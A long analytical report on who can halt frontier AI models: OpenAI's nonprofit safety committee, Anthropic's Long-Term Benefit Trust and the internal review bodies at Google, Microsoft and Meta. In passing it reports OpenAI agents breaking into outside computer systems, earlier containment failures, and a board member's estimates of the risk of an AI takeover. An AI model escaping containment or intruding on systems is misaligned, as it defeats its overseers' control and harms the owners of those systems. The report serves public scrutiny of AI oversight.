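The OpenAI Charter could in theory also require a halt, because it promises that OpenAI will stop competing with a safety-conscious rival. The attorneys general made the PBC adopt the Charter as the principles for carrying out its mission, which a lawyer in the Delaware attorney general's office called a key concession. Not For Private Gain objects that the promise does not legally bind the PBC because it is not in the certificate of incorporation.

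### The known delays

Most of the public evidence about how the committee has used its power comes from Kolter's testimony in Musk v. Altman in May 2026. He said the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models". He said it had many other times asked for information or more data before its final review, which delayed the model's release. He also said the committee had met no pushback when it exercised its authority.

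The testimony partly answers Weissman, because a committee of the nonprofit has evidently changed when OpenAI released some of its models. Not For Private Gain, which quotes the testimony, could not find out when or why the committee acted. OpenAI has not said publicly which models the committee held back, for how long, or whether the company changed them in the meantime. The formal requests may date from before the October 2025 agreements.

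The lack of pushback could mean that executives accept the committee's authority so fully that it only has to ask. It could also mean that the committee has asked only for delays they did not much mind, such as another week of tests on a model that was not quite finished. There is no public case of the committee blocking the release of a model that the company badly wanted to release when a competitor was about to launch its own.

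The informal delays may be a better sign than the formal ones because they suggest that the committee has a regular place in the release process and can make the company wait by asking for missing data. The committee does not have to accuse the chief executive of anything, as the directors did in 2023. Employees who rebelled to save Altman's job would be much less likely to rebel over two more weeks of testing.

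The committee can ask for missing data only if it knows what to ask about. OpenAI has said the committee is overseeing the inquiry into the Hugging Face incident, but Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier containment failures.

The committee also relies on employees willing to report problems. In October 2026, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed wrote to the committee and two other bodies at the company. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny breaking the company's rules and warn that their dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to speak. They have an obvious interest in presenting the dismissals this way, but they plausibly argue that safety staff see risks first. Balesni had been discussing his work on keeping models' reasoning open to monitoring with board members and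 executives. A committee needs that kind of contact to avoid depending on management's account, and other employees may now hesitate to offer it.

### Part-time members with little visible help

The committee's members are part-time directors. Not For Private Gain argued in November 2025 that they could not be expected to supervise thousands of employees on their own, and called for full-time staff and outside experts. Its September 2026 review found no public evidence that the Foundation had anyone dedicated to overseeing the business. The Foundation had made its first full-time hires only in March 2026. The people it had announced were mainly for grantmaking and general operations, and it still had no chief executive.

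Taylor, who chairs both boards, told the court in May that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization" and that the PBC was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". This was a strange description, because the nonprofit can overrule the PBC on safety. He had been asked whether the nonprofit had staff for safety research, though, so he may not have been thinking about the committee.

The Foundation could get more help. The PBC must provide the staff, research and access to models that the Foundation reasonably needs, free of charge, and if the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. Independent staff would be better, because employees borrowed from the PBC would have to criticise the work of a company they expected to return to. The Foundation can afford them, since it announced in March 2026 that it planned to spend at least $1 billion over the following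 year.

### Directors on both boards

*OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the first year under the agreements, counts eleven directors of the Foundation. Nine of them, including Altman, also sit on the PBC's board. The other two are Kolter and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined in September 2026. Every member of the committee except these two must therefore be a director of the company whose releases it reviews. Transformer reported at the time of the restructuring that the Foundation's directors largely deferred to Altman.

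The overlap could weaken the veto even if every director is honest. Someone who has approved a launch plan as a PBC director may be reluctant to judge it unsafe as a Foundation director. If the PBC defied the committee, the Foundation's board would have to enforce the committee's order largely against its own members.

Having directors sit on both boards does have some advantages. On safety and security, both roles require them to consider only the mission, so the duties should not conflict. They also know more about the company's plans than outsiders would. They must attend annual training on the duties of each role, given by the PBC's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers. Not For Private Gain doubts that even well-informed directors acting in good faith could consistently keep the roles separate. It argues that the Foundation's power to appoint and dismiss directors will be worth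 almost nothing if most of them end up loyal mainly to the PBC.

Several directors also do business with OpenAI. Not For Private Gain found that six of the ten people on the Foundation's board at the beginning of September 2026 had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Taylor runs Sierra, which builds chatbots with OpenAI's models. D'Angelo's company, Quora, is a major customer. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined in July 2026, run the banks Nubank and BNY, which also buy OpenAI's products. *OpenAI Report Card* adds that Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo personally held shares in Cerebras, a chip company that signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI about two months after the agreements.

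A customer may want a better model quickly, even though it does not want a dangerous one, and a director with shares in a supplier gains if OpenAI keeps growing. The PBC's board decides for itself whether such ties compromise a director's independence. These ties do not always predict how a director will vote. D'Angelo, for example, was running Quora when he voted to dismiss Altman in 2023.

The Foundation has its own financial interest in the PBC through a 26% stake and a warrant, which entitles it to more shares if the PBC's share value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain warns that this could bias the committee towards speed. The temptation is probably weaker than a personal stake would be, because the money would go to the Foundation's charitable work and not to the members. But a director who hopes to pay for cures for diseases might still feel it.

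The memorandum protects the committee's powers better than it protects its members. OpenAI must notify California's attorney general before making any material change to the committee's authority, and neither side can end the memorandum alone. But no clause requires notice before the Foundation's board replaces an inconvenient member, as long as the committee's chair stays off the PBC's board.

### A critic joins the committee

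Christiano's appointment answers some of these doubts. He used to lead OpenAI's work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, and later headed AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute, according to *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026). The OpenAI Foundation put him on its board and on the committee, and made him a non-voting observer on the PBC's board.

In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He said his decision to join was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices in particular, and he was encouraged that the committee's other members took the danger seriously.

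Ammon News' *OpenAI adds a prominent AI doomer to its board of directors* (2026) places Christiano's appointment amid renewed scrutiny of OpenAI's safety procedures, after the company's agents had broken into outside computer systems. That scrutiny gave OpenAI a reason to want a well-known critic, and *OpenAI Report Card* describes the appointment as looking more like public relations than proactive governance. It may have been partly public relations, but Christiano has a vote on the committee regardless of the company's motives.

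Two months later he called for a partial stop. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that he wanted AI developers to stop improving their training algorithms until they can prevent theft. He thought this would take months, possibly a year. Otherwise, he reasoned, if a company slowed down for safety, an adversary could steal its methods and race ahead. In September he had put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over the following year at 4%. By November he thought the chance of an AI takeover within a year was closer to 10% than to 1%.

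He was speaking as a private citizen, admitted that few people shared his view, and did not say what his colleagues thought. At least one committee member would therefore like OpenAI to stop part of its development work, as well as some of its releases. He would need other members' votes, and on the stricter reading of the memorandum the committee could not order such a stop even if every member agreed.

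Christiano also wrote that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". OpenAI has so far published too little about the committee's decisions for outsiders to judge them that way.

### The annual report and the stock market listing

The agreements gave the Foundation a year to find a second director who would not sit on the PBC's board. Vélez and Vince did not count because they joined both boards. Christiano's appointment met the requirement several weeks before the deadline, as even *OpenAI Report Card* accepts.

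The PBC must also publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year. Not For Private Gain had found none by early September 2026, and none seems to have appeared by early December, more than thirteen months after the restructuring. The memorandum sets no calendar date, so OpenAI has some room to argue that it is not late. Not For Private Gain wants the report to explain when and how the committee has delayed releases, and what staff and money it has. The memorandum requires only that the report demonstrate progress, so OpenAI could probably comply without mentioning the committee.

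A stock market listing would further test the arrangement. OpenAI filed preliminary paperwork for one in June 2026, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI files paperwork opening the door to becoming a publicly traded company* (2026). Its finance chief told employees in August that it would be a public company in 2027 or sooner. By September, OpenAI had not publicly confirmed that the Class N rights and the committee's contract would survive a listing, and Not For Private Gain has asked it to do so.

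Going public would not automatically cancel these rights, since many listed companies have a special class of shares that controls the board. To weaken the Class N rights, OpenAI would need the Foundation board's approval, and the board would have to give California's attorney general at least 21 days' notice before consenting. The greater risk is that the Foundation's board, most of whose members also run the PBC, might agree to a change because investors wanted it.

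New shares would also reduce the Foundation's percentage of the company, as earlier fundraising may already have done. Not For Private Gain calculates that the Foundation's 26% stake could have fallen to about 22% after OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026. A smaller stake makes it easier for other stockholders to assemble the two-thirds they need to dismiss a director.

A stock market listing might make the committee's powers clearer. US securities rules generally require a company that sells shares to the public to describe the rights of each class of shares and to file its material contracts. If OpenAI's lawyers decide that its contract with the Foundation is material, investors will be able to check whether the approval right covers training.

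## The power to choose directors at Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Paul Christiano was one of the first five trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust and later joined OpenAI's safety committee. OpenAI's committee can halt a release itself, but Anthropic's trustees have to act on a model through the directors they elect.

### The 2023 design

Anthropic had planned something like the Trust since 2021, when it wrote a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" into the documents for an early sale of shares. The committee was not due to elect a director until 2023. In the meantime, Anthropic had lawyers look for weaknesses in the design, and its board spent a year interviewing possible members. In 2023 the company created Class T stock, which carries the right to elect certain directors, and gave all of it to the Trust.

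The other four original trustees were Jason Matheny, head of the research organisation RAND; Kanika Bahl, head of the charity Evidence Action; Zach Robinson, interim head of the nonprofit Effective Ventures US; and Neil Buddy Shah, head of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, who chaired the group.

The Trust is a purpose trust under Delaware law. Morley and colleagues liken its trustees to the directors of a nonprofit hospital, because both choose their own successors. The trustees serve one-year terms so that they regularly reassess one another. They must consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive before appointing a new trustee, but the trustees make the decision. The trustees hold no equity in Anthropic.

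The trustees must use their powers to see that Anthropic balances the three interests a PBC has to weigh, not to promote safety alone. Anthropic's stated public purpose is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Its directors have to strike the same balance, so they can consider what stopping a training run would cost investors, though the law would also let them decide that the danger matters more. OpenAI's directors, by contrast, must ignore stockholders' financial interests when they decide a safety question.

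The Trust's designers wanted to change whom the directors answer to. Ordinary directors depend on stockholders for their seats and are often paid in shares, which pushes them towards stockholders' financial interests. Anthropic described the Trust as "a different kind of stockholder" that would hold directors to account without seeking a financial return.

Anthropic did not expect the trustees to intervene in ordinary business, where it argued that commercial success and the public good seldom conflict. It said the Trust was for extreme events and long-range questions. For example, the trustees could ensure that executives had good reason to test future models for catastrophic risks, or to secure them against theft by foreign governments, even if a competitor got to market first as a result. This distinction is hard to apply to a training run, because a reason to stop the run may emerge only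 after it has been treated as ordinary business.

The Trust gained its power in stages. At first it could elect one of five directors, and this was to rise to two and then three as time passed or as Anthropic raised more money. Anthropic phased in the power because it saw the Trust as an experiment and wanted room to correct it. It also thought that a young company works best with few people to satisfy, while a mature one affects more outsiders and needs more checks. *Anthropic's certificate of incorporation*, a 2024 blog post about the company's charter, gives the date for the last stage as 24 May 2027 or, if earlier, eight months after the board determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion. The board has since grown to seven seats, and the Trust has the right to fill four of them.

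### The share classes after the listing

Anthropic rearranged its shares for its stock market listing in November 2026. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the preliminary prospectus filed on 26 October, describes five classes of common stock.

| Class | Main holders | Voting rights | Financial rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders | One vote per share, together 49.9% of general votes | Yes |
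| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |
| T | The Trust (one share) | Elects and removes the Class T directors | No |
| F | The founders' company (one share) | 50.1% of general votes, including for the other directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The Class F share belongs to a company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders: Dario and Daniela Amodei, Jared Kaplan, Jack Clark, Christopher Olah, Tom Brown and Sam McCandlish. It keeps 50.1% of the general votes however many new shares Anthropic issues. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that each founder also owns about 240 million Class A shares, which by his figures gives them roughly a tenth of the company together. Each has pledged to give away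 80% of their stake. Without the Class F share, they would be far from a majority. According to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*, the plan was meant to help insulate the founders from pressure by outside shareholders.

The founders' share of the vote decides who fills the three board seats that the Trust does not fill. Before the listing, private investors holding Anthropic's preferred stock elected one of those three directors. Popular AI (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* that the Trust and the founders can now choose every director between them. Anthropic warns buyers of Class A shares that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote.

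A majority of the founders must agree on how to vote the Class F share, or its votes are split in the same proportions as those of Class A holders. The Class F share expires once fewer than three founders have been at Anthropic for 90 days, while the Class T share has no expiry date. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, therefore expects the founders to largely run Anthropic indefinitely, with the Trust taking over once enough of them have left.

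KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters article on the prospectus, explains that the directors will also be divided into three groups at that point and serve three-year terms. This slows down a hostile takeover, because a buyer cannot replace the whole board in one year. It could also weaken the Trust. Under Delaware's default rule, stockholders can remove a director from such a board only for cause, such as serious misconduct, and an honest disagreement about safety would not qualify. A charter can make an exception, and the Trust would need one to keep its current power to remove directors.

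Class E shares give employees a say on a few questions. Shortly before the filing, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) described the shares as tie-breaking votes on some corporate issues. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. Even if they could do so for only one of the Trust's four seats, the limit would be serious, because the Trust would then control only three of the board's seven seats.

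### The trustees and directors

Shah is the only original trustee left. In late October 2026, the other trustees were Richard Fontaine, who runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve, whom the Trust appointed in July; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist who had just joined. The fifth seat was empty. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, left it in August to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer.

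The Trust had also left one of its four board seats empty since Jay Kreps, who runs the software company Confluent, resigned in May. The pseudonymous blogger loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, lists the Trust's three directors as Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis; and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The remaining directors were Dario Amodei, the chief executive; his sister Daniela Amodei, the company's president, who chairs the board; and Yasmin Razavi, whom the preferred stockholders had elected. Anthropic's *Announcements* has no entry about a new trustee or director from 28 October to 10 November, when the company began presenting its share offer to investors.

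Narasimhan and Liddell make up the board's safety and risk committee. The Trust fills both their seats, so trustees who are worried about a model have two obvious directors to contact. But this committee is part of Anthropic's own board, whereas OpenAI's equivalent committee belongs to a separate nonprofit. Unless the board has given the committee the power to act alone, its two members would need two more votes to stop anything.

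Daniela Amodei, a founder of Anthropic, sits on the company's nominating committee. At most companies this committee proposes candidates for the board, and Nasdaq normally requires its members to be independent, which would exclude her. But Nasdaq exempts any "controlled company", and Anthropic is one because of the independent Trust's power over its board.

### Advice, notice and information

According to Popular AI, Anthropic states in its prospectus that the trustees have no authority over day-to-day management or setting strategy. They cannot cancel a training run, order a safety test or dismiss the chief executive. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article published four days before the filing, described the Trust as able to block important decisions. Judging by the prospectus, the Trust can block a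 decision about a model only through the directors it elects.

The trustees advise the board and the executives, especially on major decisions about AI's risks and its effects on society. They also have a right to advance notice of certain actions. These include transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else and transferring a majority of the company's shares, according to loops. Neither example would cover the start of a training run. According to the 2024 post on the charter, the notice period for a large transfer of votes was five days. Notice gives the trustees a chance to ask their directors to object.

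Trustees can ask about a training run, because an agreement with Anthropic entitles them to any information or resources reasonably appropriate to the Trust's purpose. The company may refuse in some cases, for example to keep customers' information confidential or to avoid a clearly unreasonable expense. Test results for an unreleased model would not usually fall under either exception. But the trustees have to know enough to ask for them, and all four have other jobs. The chair of OpenAI's committee has an advantage because he automatically receives whatever OpenAI's directors regularly receive.

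### A vote to stop a training run

Suppose the trustees see alarming test results from a model still in training and want the run to stop, but Dario Amodei wants it to continue. They first put their case to him and the board. If he doesn't change his mind, they need the directors to pass a motion ordering a halt.

With all seven seats filled, the Trust's four directors can pass the motion four to three, even if both Amodeis and the seventh director vote against it. But if one of the four votes with management, the motion fails three to four.

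With one of the Trust's seats vacant, as in October 2026, the same disagreement produces a three-to-three tie. Under the charter in force before the listing, the chief executive could break a tie if he was a director and had no conflict of interest in the vote. Dario Amodei would therefore have settled a dispute about his own decision. Loops expected Anthropic to amend the charter again just before the listing, so this rule may no longer be in force.

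Whether the rule survived makes no difference to a motion to stop training, because Delaware law ordinarily requires a majority of the directors present to pass a motion, so a tie defeats it. The rule matters more when management needs the board's approval. If Amodei asked the directors for money to extend the run, a tie would normally mean a refusal, but with the tie-breaking vote he could approve his own request.

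With a seat empty, the trustees could still win a vote four to two if they persuaded one of the other three directors. Before the listing, the director elected by investors was perhaps the most likely to agree, at least if a dangerous model also threatened the company's value. The founders' share now determines who fills that seat too.

This count also assumes that the directors chosen by the Trust agree with the trustees. But each director must judge independently how to balance the three interests, and might decide in good faith that the test results do not justify a halt. Hastings, Narasimhan and Liddell are used to running large organisations, and they would hear from a chief executive who knows far more about AI than they do. If four directors ordered a halt and Amodei refused, the same four could dismiss him, but OpenAI's directors found in 2023 that a chief executive's dismissal can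 be hard to sustain.

### Replacing a reluctant director

If all seven seats are filled and one of the Trust's directors has voted with management, the trustees can remove that director, because the Class T share carries the power to remove directors as well as elect them. But the trustees must first agree among themselves, and with only four in office they could split two to two, which would presumably leave the director in place.

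Removing the director only turns a defeat by three votes to four into a tie, so the training goes on. To stop it, the trustees also need to find a fourth director who shares their concern, and any sensible candidate will want to study the evidence before voting. They would do best to find that person before they remove anybody. After Kreps resigned, the Trust left his seat empty for more than four months. It could surely move faster in an emergency, but even a search of a few weeks might last longer than the rest of the training run.

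The trustees might get their way just by threatening to remove a director, who may prefer changing sides to losing the seat. But the threat is unlikely to frighten someone like Hastings, a billionaire who does not need to be on Anthropic's board. Carrying it out would also be awkward, because a listed company has to disclose a director's departure. The trustees would probably have to defend their decision in public, perhaps without being able to reveal the test results behind it.

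The founders might also resist the replacement. If Mowshowitz is right that the founders and employees can together overrule the Trust, the employees could decide whether the trustees get their fourth vote. At OpenAI, nearly all the employees sided with the chief executive.

### Changing or ending the Trust

Anthropic made the Trust difficult, but not impossible, to change. Morley and colleagues describe three ways to do it. The trustees and stockholders can agree on an amendment. The trustees and directors could also agree on one, but only until the Trust gained the power to elect most of the board. A large enough supermajority of stockholders can change the Trust without the trustees' consent.

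Anthropic calls this last route a "failsafe", reasoning that people rarely get something so new right on the first try. It made the required supermajority rise as the Trust's power grew. Fortune (2026) reported on a paper that favors Anthropic's structure over OpenAI's but identifies the investors' power to terminate the Trust as a key difference between them.

The failsafe protects investors against trustees who misuse their position. But if the trustees stopped a profitable model, the people who lost money could also try to take away the trustees' power. The losses could be very large, since investors were expected to value Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, according to KSL.

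The size of this danger depends on whose votes count. If votes under the failsafe are counted as they are on general matters in the prospectus, the founders hold 50.1% of them, and no supermajority can form without their support. The founders could not end the Trust alone either. With an 85% threshold, for example, they would need about 70% of the other votes. Amazon's and Google's Class N shares would not help much, because they ordinarily carry no votes. On this reading, outside investors cannot get rid of the trustees against the founders' wishes, but founders who had fallen out with the trustees could ask investors for help.

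The charter also restricts changes to the Trust's rights. *Anthropic's certificate of incorporation*, based on a 2024 reading of the charter, reports that any amendment to those rights needed the votes of at least 75% of the directors as well as a supermajority of stockholders. On a board of five, that meant four directors, so once the Trust had elected three, at least two of them would have had to agree.

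Loops read Anthropic's charter, as amended in September 2026, and found no provision that would let other stockholders override the Trust. The Class T share could become ordinary stock only with the Trust's consent. Loops inferred that any power to dissolve the Trust must be in the trust agreement, a separate document that was not public.

If that is correct, the charter protects the share better than it protects the trustees. A supermajority that can rewrite the trust agreement might change how trustees are chosen without taking the share from the trust.

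Anthropic has also considered what would happen if someone with no commitment to its mission came to hold the Class T stock. The company's directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions, so they would still have a duty to balance the three interests. But that duty leaves them a great deal of discretion, and the person electing most of them might want them to use it differently.

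### Whether the Trust has real power

The blog post *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* mainly criticized the failsafe. It objected that Anthropic had never publicly shown that the Trust could do anything stockholders disliked. Its author later obtained the charter and found it slightly reassuring, because it contained no obvious trap. The larger doubts remained, since the trust agreement was still secret.

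One of those doubts was about a clause that lets the company, and groups of stockholders who have held enough shares for long enough, enforce the Trust. The author feared that they could use the clause to control the trustees. An independent person replied that such clauses are normal in Delaware and matter only if the trustees break the rules. Somebody has to be able to enforce a purpose trust, so this reply seems right, though incomplete.

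The claim that the Trust is powerless is weaker now than when it was made. The Trust can elect a majority of the board, and the founders' votes make a revolt by outside investors much less likely to succeed. But in a dispute over a training run, the trustees' most likely opponents are the founders. The listing gave the founders control of the other three board seats, and perhaps a way to overrule the Trust with the employees' help.

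According to a comment on *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, the Trust exists to act against the interests of people with enormous incentives, and a poorly drafted agreement could unintentionally leave it without practical power. Its author, with OpenAI in mind, also warns that actual power inside an AI company may not match what is on paper.

### Secrecy

As of early October 2026, Anthropic had published neither the trust agreement nor a voting agreement to which the Trust appears to be a party. Loops thought the voting agreement might require the trustees to choose directors in certain ways, and argued that the public has an interest in knowing who governs increasingly capable models. The Wall Street Journal article in Bilanz likewise called the Trust opaque and criticized its undisclosed rules.

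Later that month, the prospectus addressed part of this criticism by describing the share classes and the limits of the trustees' authority. Loops had expected the listing to bring out more documents and conceded that a delay of a month or two would do little harm. But the Trust was by then more than three years old, and outsiders had been unable to verify much of its independence. Anthropic's employees might also need to see the rules, because an engineer ordered to stop a training run after a disputed change of directors will want to know whether the new board is legitimate.

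### Expertise and independence

Anthropic says the trustees are meant to have expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Christiano, the clearest example of a trustee with AI safety expertise, left in April 2024. The four trustees in office in October 2026 came from global health, national security, economics and physics. Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body and not an AI safety body.

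There is a reasonable case for the present trustees, whose main job of choosing directors calls for good judgement of people. Bernanke led the Federal Reserve through the financial crisis of 2008. Stubbs belongs to JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government on defence, and Daniela Amodei praised him for following the evidence "even when it went against the prevailing wisdom of the field". If the trustees need technical help, they can ask Anthropic for resources, which might include money for outside experts.

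These are good qualifications for picking a board. To stop a training run, the trustees would also have to recognise from incomplete test results that a model was dangerous, and then persuade four directors to overrule some of the most accomplished AI researchers in the world. None of the known directors is an AI safety researcher. The experts with the best access to the model would be Anthropic's own staff, who work for the executives the trustees would be opposing.

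The rule against holding equity removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but not every one. Cuéllar went straight from supervising Anthropic to working for it. He may have been independent as a trustee, but his former colleagues now know that such a move is possible, and a trustee who hopes to make one has a reason not to quarrel with the chief executive.

The Harvard Crimson's *Former Harvard AI Adviser Joins Anthropic Oversight Trust Weeks After Stepping Down* (2026) reports that Stubbs, as an AI adviser, had helped Harvard's arts and sciences faculty get access to leading AI models, including Anthropic's Claude. He left that role weeks before joining the trust but stayed on the faculty's committee on generative AI. This is a much weaker tie than a job offer, and a university that buys an AI service has little reason to want its supplier to take dangerous risks.

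Vacancies may do the Trust more practical harm than any of these ties. In 2024 the blogger who wrote the two critical posts was already complaining that the Trust had not replaced Matheny or Christiano and had left a board seat empty. Loops made a similar complaint in October 2026 and urged the Trust to fill Kreps's seat. While that seat is empty, the Trust's directors cannot outvote the other three.

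## Safety committees without a veto at Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI

Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI leave the decision to build a frontier model to management. Committees of employees and executives may review a model before its release, and some can approve or refuse it, but only because senior management lets them. None of the four companies has an outside body comparable to OpenAI's Foundation or Anthropic's trustees with a legal right to intervene.

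### DeepMind's bid for independence

Google bought DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, in 2014. DeepMind's founders, who included Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, obtained a promise of an ethics board as part of the sale, but Google never publicly named the board's members.

DeepMind's founders spent years negotiating with Google for more autonomy. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that they had proposed, among other ideas, a legal structure used by nonprofits, because they thought no single company should control AI as powerful as they hoped to build. Google ended the talks that spring. According to the newspaper, a board made up mostly of senior Google executives would oversee the ethics of DeepMind's work instead.

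DeepMind's founders were in a weak position because they had already sold the company to Google, which paid for its research and had no legal reason to give up control. Anthropic's founders, by contrast, had planned their Trust before later investors bought in. DeepMind was also never a charity, so no attorney general could intervene as two did at OpenAI.

In August 2026, *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (Pichai and Hassabis, 2026) announced that Demis Hassabis was giving up the title of DeepMind chief executive and becoming chairman. Koray Kavukcuoglu took over daily operations and reports directly to Sundar Pichai, who runs both Google and its parent company, Alphabet. Engineers said the laboratory was losing some of its independence, according to *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026). Google disputed that power was shifting to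 its California headquarters and said DeepMind would keep separate leadership and research autonomy. Pichai or a successor could still withdraw that autonomy.

### Google's 2019 council

In March 2019, Google announced an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council of eight outsiders. Google planned four meetings a year and a published summary of the discussions. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023), in *How to design an AI ethics board*, report that two of the appointments led to petitions inside Google. One was that of Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, whose views on transgender rights many employees objected to. Another member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, resigned in protest at how Google had set up the council. Google dissolved the council about a week after announcing it.

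The council never gave any advice, so nobody knows whether Google would have followed it. Google could end the council so quickly because it had no legal existence of its own, and no contract, stockholder or regulator prevented Google from doing so. The petitioners showed that a company's employees can bring down a body whose members they reject, though they were not trying to protect a product from safety advice.

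### Who reviews a model at Google

DeepMind's Launch Review forum approves the release of models, according to Google's *Progress Report* (2026), which does not say who sits on the forum. A separate AGI Futures Council consists of senior Google managers and Alphabet directors. It makes recommendations to Google's management and Alphabet's board, which include the council's own members.

DeepMind has two councils of its own. Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* describes a Responsibility and Safety Council under Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, and Helen King, a vice president. This council judges projects against Google's AI Principles and advises the project teams. Legg leads an AGI Safety Council concerned with extreme risks. Management can change the principles that the first council applies. In February 2025, as Nolan notes, Google removed from them a promise not to build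 AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms.

When a model reaches one of the danger thresholds in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), an "appropriate governance function" must find the remaining risk acceptable before Google releases the model. The framework does not identify this body, which may be the Launch Review forum. The framework's governance section is one paragraph long. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls that section thin and criticizes the framework's reliance on internal judgement.

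The framework requires the same approval before "high-risk" uses inside Google, such as automating AI research, if a model might escape human control or greatly speed up that research. Google's rules are clearer on this point than OpenAI's agreement with California, but Google wrote them and can change them.

The framework gives reviewers fewer grounds to object during training than before release. It requires safeguards against misuse only before a model's external release, and explicitly does not make them a condition of further development. Security against theft is a condition, so under the framework a model with dangerous abilities and poor security should not be trained further. But Google can decide that its existing security is adequate, for example because it matches what other companies apply to similar models.

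The employees who make these judgements ultimately work for Pichai, who could presumably approve a release they had refused. Alphabet's board could overrule him. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold most of Alphabet's votes through a special class of shares, so they can choose the board.

### Moving the reviewers

Google has repeatedly reorganised its responsible AI teams. Early in 2024 its Responsible Innovation team, then the main internal watchdog on AI ethics, lost its leader and faced restructuring, according to OODA Loop's *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog*. The team belonged to Google's global affairs organisation. Later that year, Google announced in *Building for our AI future* that it would move other responsible AI teams into DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled".

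DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reports that Google was due in September 2026 to move about 90 members of DeepMind's AI responsibility team into global affairs, which handles lobbying and public policy. The team tests models for risks, including those involving chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Some members feared that they would lose independence and access to the developers. King, who leads the team, replied that it would keep its staff numbers, computing resources and access to DeepMind, according to Darth Sahara's *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind* (2026). Google said that combining its safety and responsibility teams would increase their influence.

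Taking evaluators out of a laboratory that is racing to release a model has some merit, because their managers are no longer responsible for meeting its deadlines. But Google's global affairs team has to persuade governments to regulate the company's AI lightly, and a frightening test result would make that harder. A team reporting to Alphabet's board would avoid both pressures.

On 30 September 2026 Google said it would withhold Gemini 4 Argon, its most powerful model, from the public for the time being and give access only to a limited group, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The decision probably set Google back, because an earlier model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, had missed several release dates that summer and Google was trying to catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic. Managers at a company without a private veto can therefore still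 hold back a model the company badly needs, but they can also reverse the decision without anyone else's approval.

### Microsoft

Microsoft trains its own models and sells OpenAI's, some of which it used to review through the two companies' joint safety board. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) tracks five kinds of danger, including cyberattacks and loss of control. According to its submission to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, Microsoft may deploy a model rated low or medium risk with appropriate safeguards, but a model rated high or critical needs further review and protection first.

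Microsoft's executives make the final decision. According to *Appendix*, an online guide to the ethics practices of Microsoft and OpenAI, an earlier version of the framework required executive officers' approval for any model rated critical, based on a written case that its benefits outweighed the remaining risks. The 2025 version also committed Microsoft to pause development and deployment if it found a risk it could not sufficiently reduce. That commitment covers training, but the executives who want the model would be responsible for enforcing it.

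Microsoft also has a committee called Aether, which advises the company's leaders and invites engineers to join its working groups. It had about 20 members when Schuett and colleagues wrote about it. Microsoft's board could overrule the executives, and it is freer to do so than Alphabet's board because no founder controls most of Microsoft's votes.

### Meta

In its 2025 safety framework, Meta said it would stop developing a model whose risk it rated as critical and could not reduce. Researchers inside and outside the company contributed to the rating, and its senior decision-makers reviewed it. Meta has since published an Advanced AI Scaling Framework and a safety report on its Muse Spark model. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* finds that recent documents like these state thresholds and release procedures much more explicitly than early safety reports did.

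More explicit procedures do not change who controls Meta. Mark Zuckerberg is its chief executive and chairman, and his special shares carry most of the votes. If directors ordered him to stop a training run, they would need his votes to keep their seats.

Meta has, however, agreed to carry out the rulings of its Oversight Board, which reviews individual decisions to remove or keep content on Facebook and Instagram rather than decisions about AI development. Meta pays into a purpose trust several years in advance, and the trust funds a company that contracts with the board's members. Schuett and colleagues put the budget at $20 million a year. Meta chose the first trustees, but a committee of the board selects its new members, who serve three-year terms.

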